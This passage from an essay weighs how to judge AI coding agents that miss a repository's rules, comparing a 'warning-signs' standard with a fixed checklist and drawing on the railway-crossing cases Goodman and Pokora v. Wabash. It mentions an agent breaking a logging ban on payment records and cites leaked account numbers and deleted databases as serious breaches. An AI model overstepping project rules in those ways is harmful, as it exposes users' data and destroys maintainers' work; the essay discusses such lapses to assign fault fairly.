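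Maintainers could abuse a standard too. Under the whole-repository standard, they could leave a rule anywhere and blame whoever missed it. Under the warning-signs standard, a buried rule binds only people whose work gives them a reason to look for it, so burying a rule mostly hurts the project. A maintainer could still pad the contribution guide to 20,000 words, but an agent can read that for about 8 cents at the earlier token price. Length alone is therefore a weak excuse for not opening the guide, though it's a good reason to forgive a lapse on a minor point.

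The most serious objection to the warning-signs standard is that signs look obvious in hindsight. Someone who knows about the logging ban will see the payment record as a glaring clue. One remedy is to show the log to a programmer who doesn't know which rule the agent broke, and ask where they would have stopped to check. If they wouldn't have stopped either, the agent isn't at fault. This also keeps the standard from depending on what a particular model notices, since that would excuse the least attentive models.

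### A fixed list or a judgment in each case

US courts once disagreed about a similar choice for drivers at railway crossings. In *Baltimore & Ohio v. Goodman*, the Supreme Court remarked that a driver who can't otherwise tell whether a train is close must stop and get out to look. The Court limited that rule in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway Co.* (1934). John Pokora, an ice dealer, stopped his truck at a crossing in Springfield, Illinois, where a row of boxcars blocked his view. He listened, heard no bell or whistle, and drove on, and a passenger train hit him. The lower courts ruled against him without letting a jury decide whether he had been careful enough.

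Justice Cardozo, writing for the Court, sent the case back. He reasoned that drivers rarely get out to look and that doing so often does no good, because a train can arrive while the driver is walking back to the truck. He urged caution about fixed rules that have no basis in ordinary practice, and left unusual situations to the jury. But he kept the ordinary duty to look along the track from the driver's seat when that would help.

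The warning-signs standard has much the same structure. Opening the contribution guide is like looking from the seat, and it can be a fixed requirement because contributors already accept it. Searching for a distant comment is more like getting out of the truck, so whether the agent should have done it depends on the circumstances. But a local copy of a repository doesn't change while the agent reads it, so an extra look is less likely to be wasted. An agent's fixed list of required checks can reasonably be longer than a driver's.

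A fixed list is also much quicker to apply, which matters because a maintainer may have only two minutes for a pull request, while a jury can spend days on one collision. Most breaches do so little harm that arguing over warning signs isn't worth the time. It is better to save that argument for serious breaches, such as leaked account numbers and deleted databases, and use the list for everything else. When agents keep missing the same kind of sign, developers can add a check for it to the list, such as reading the top of every file an agent edits.
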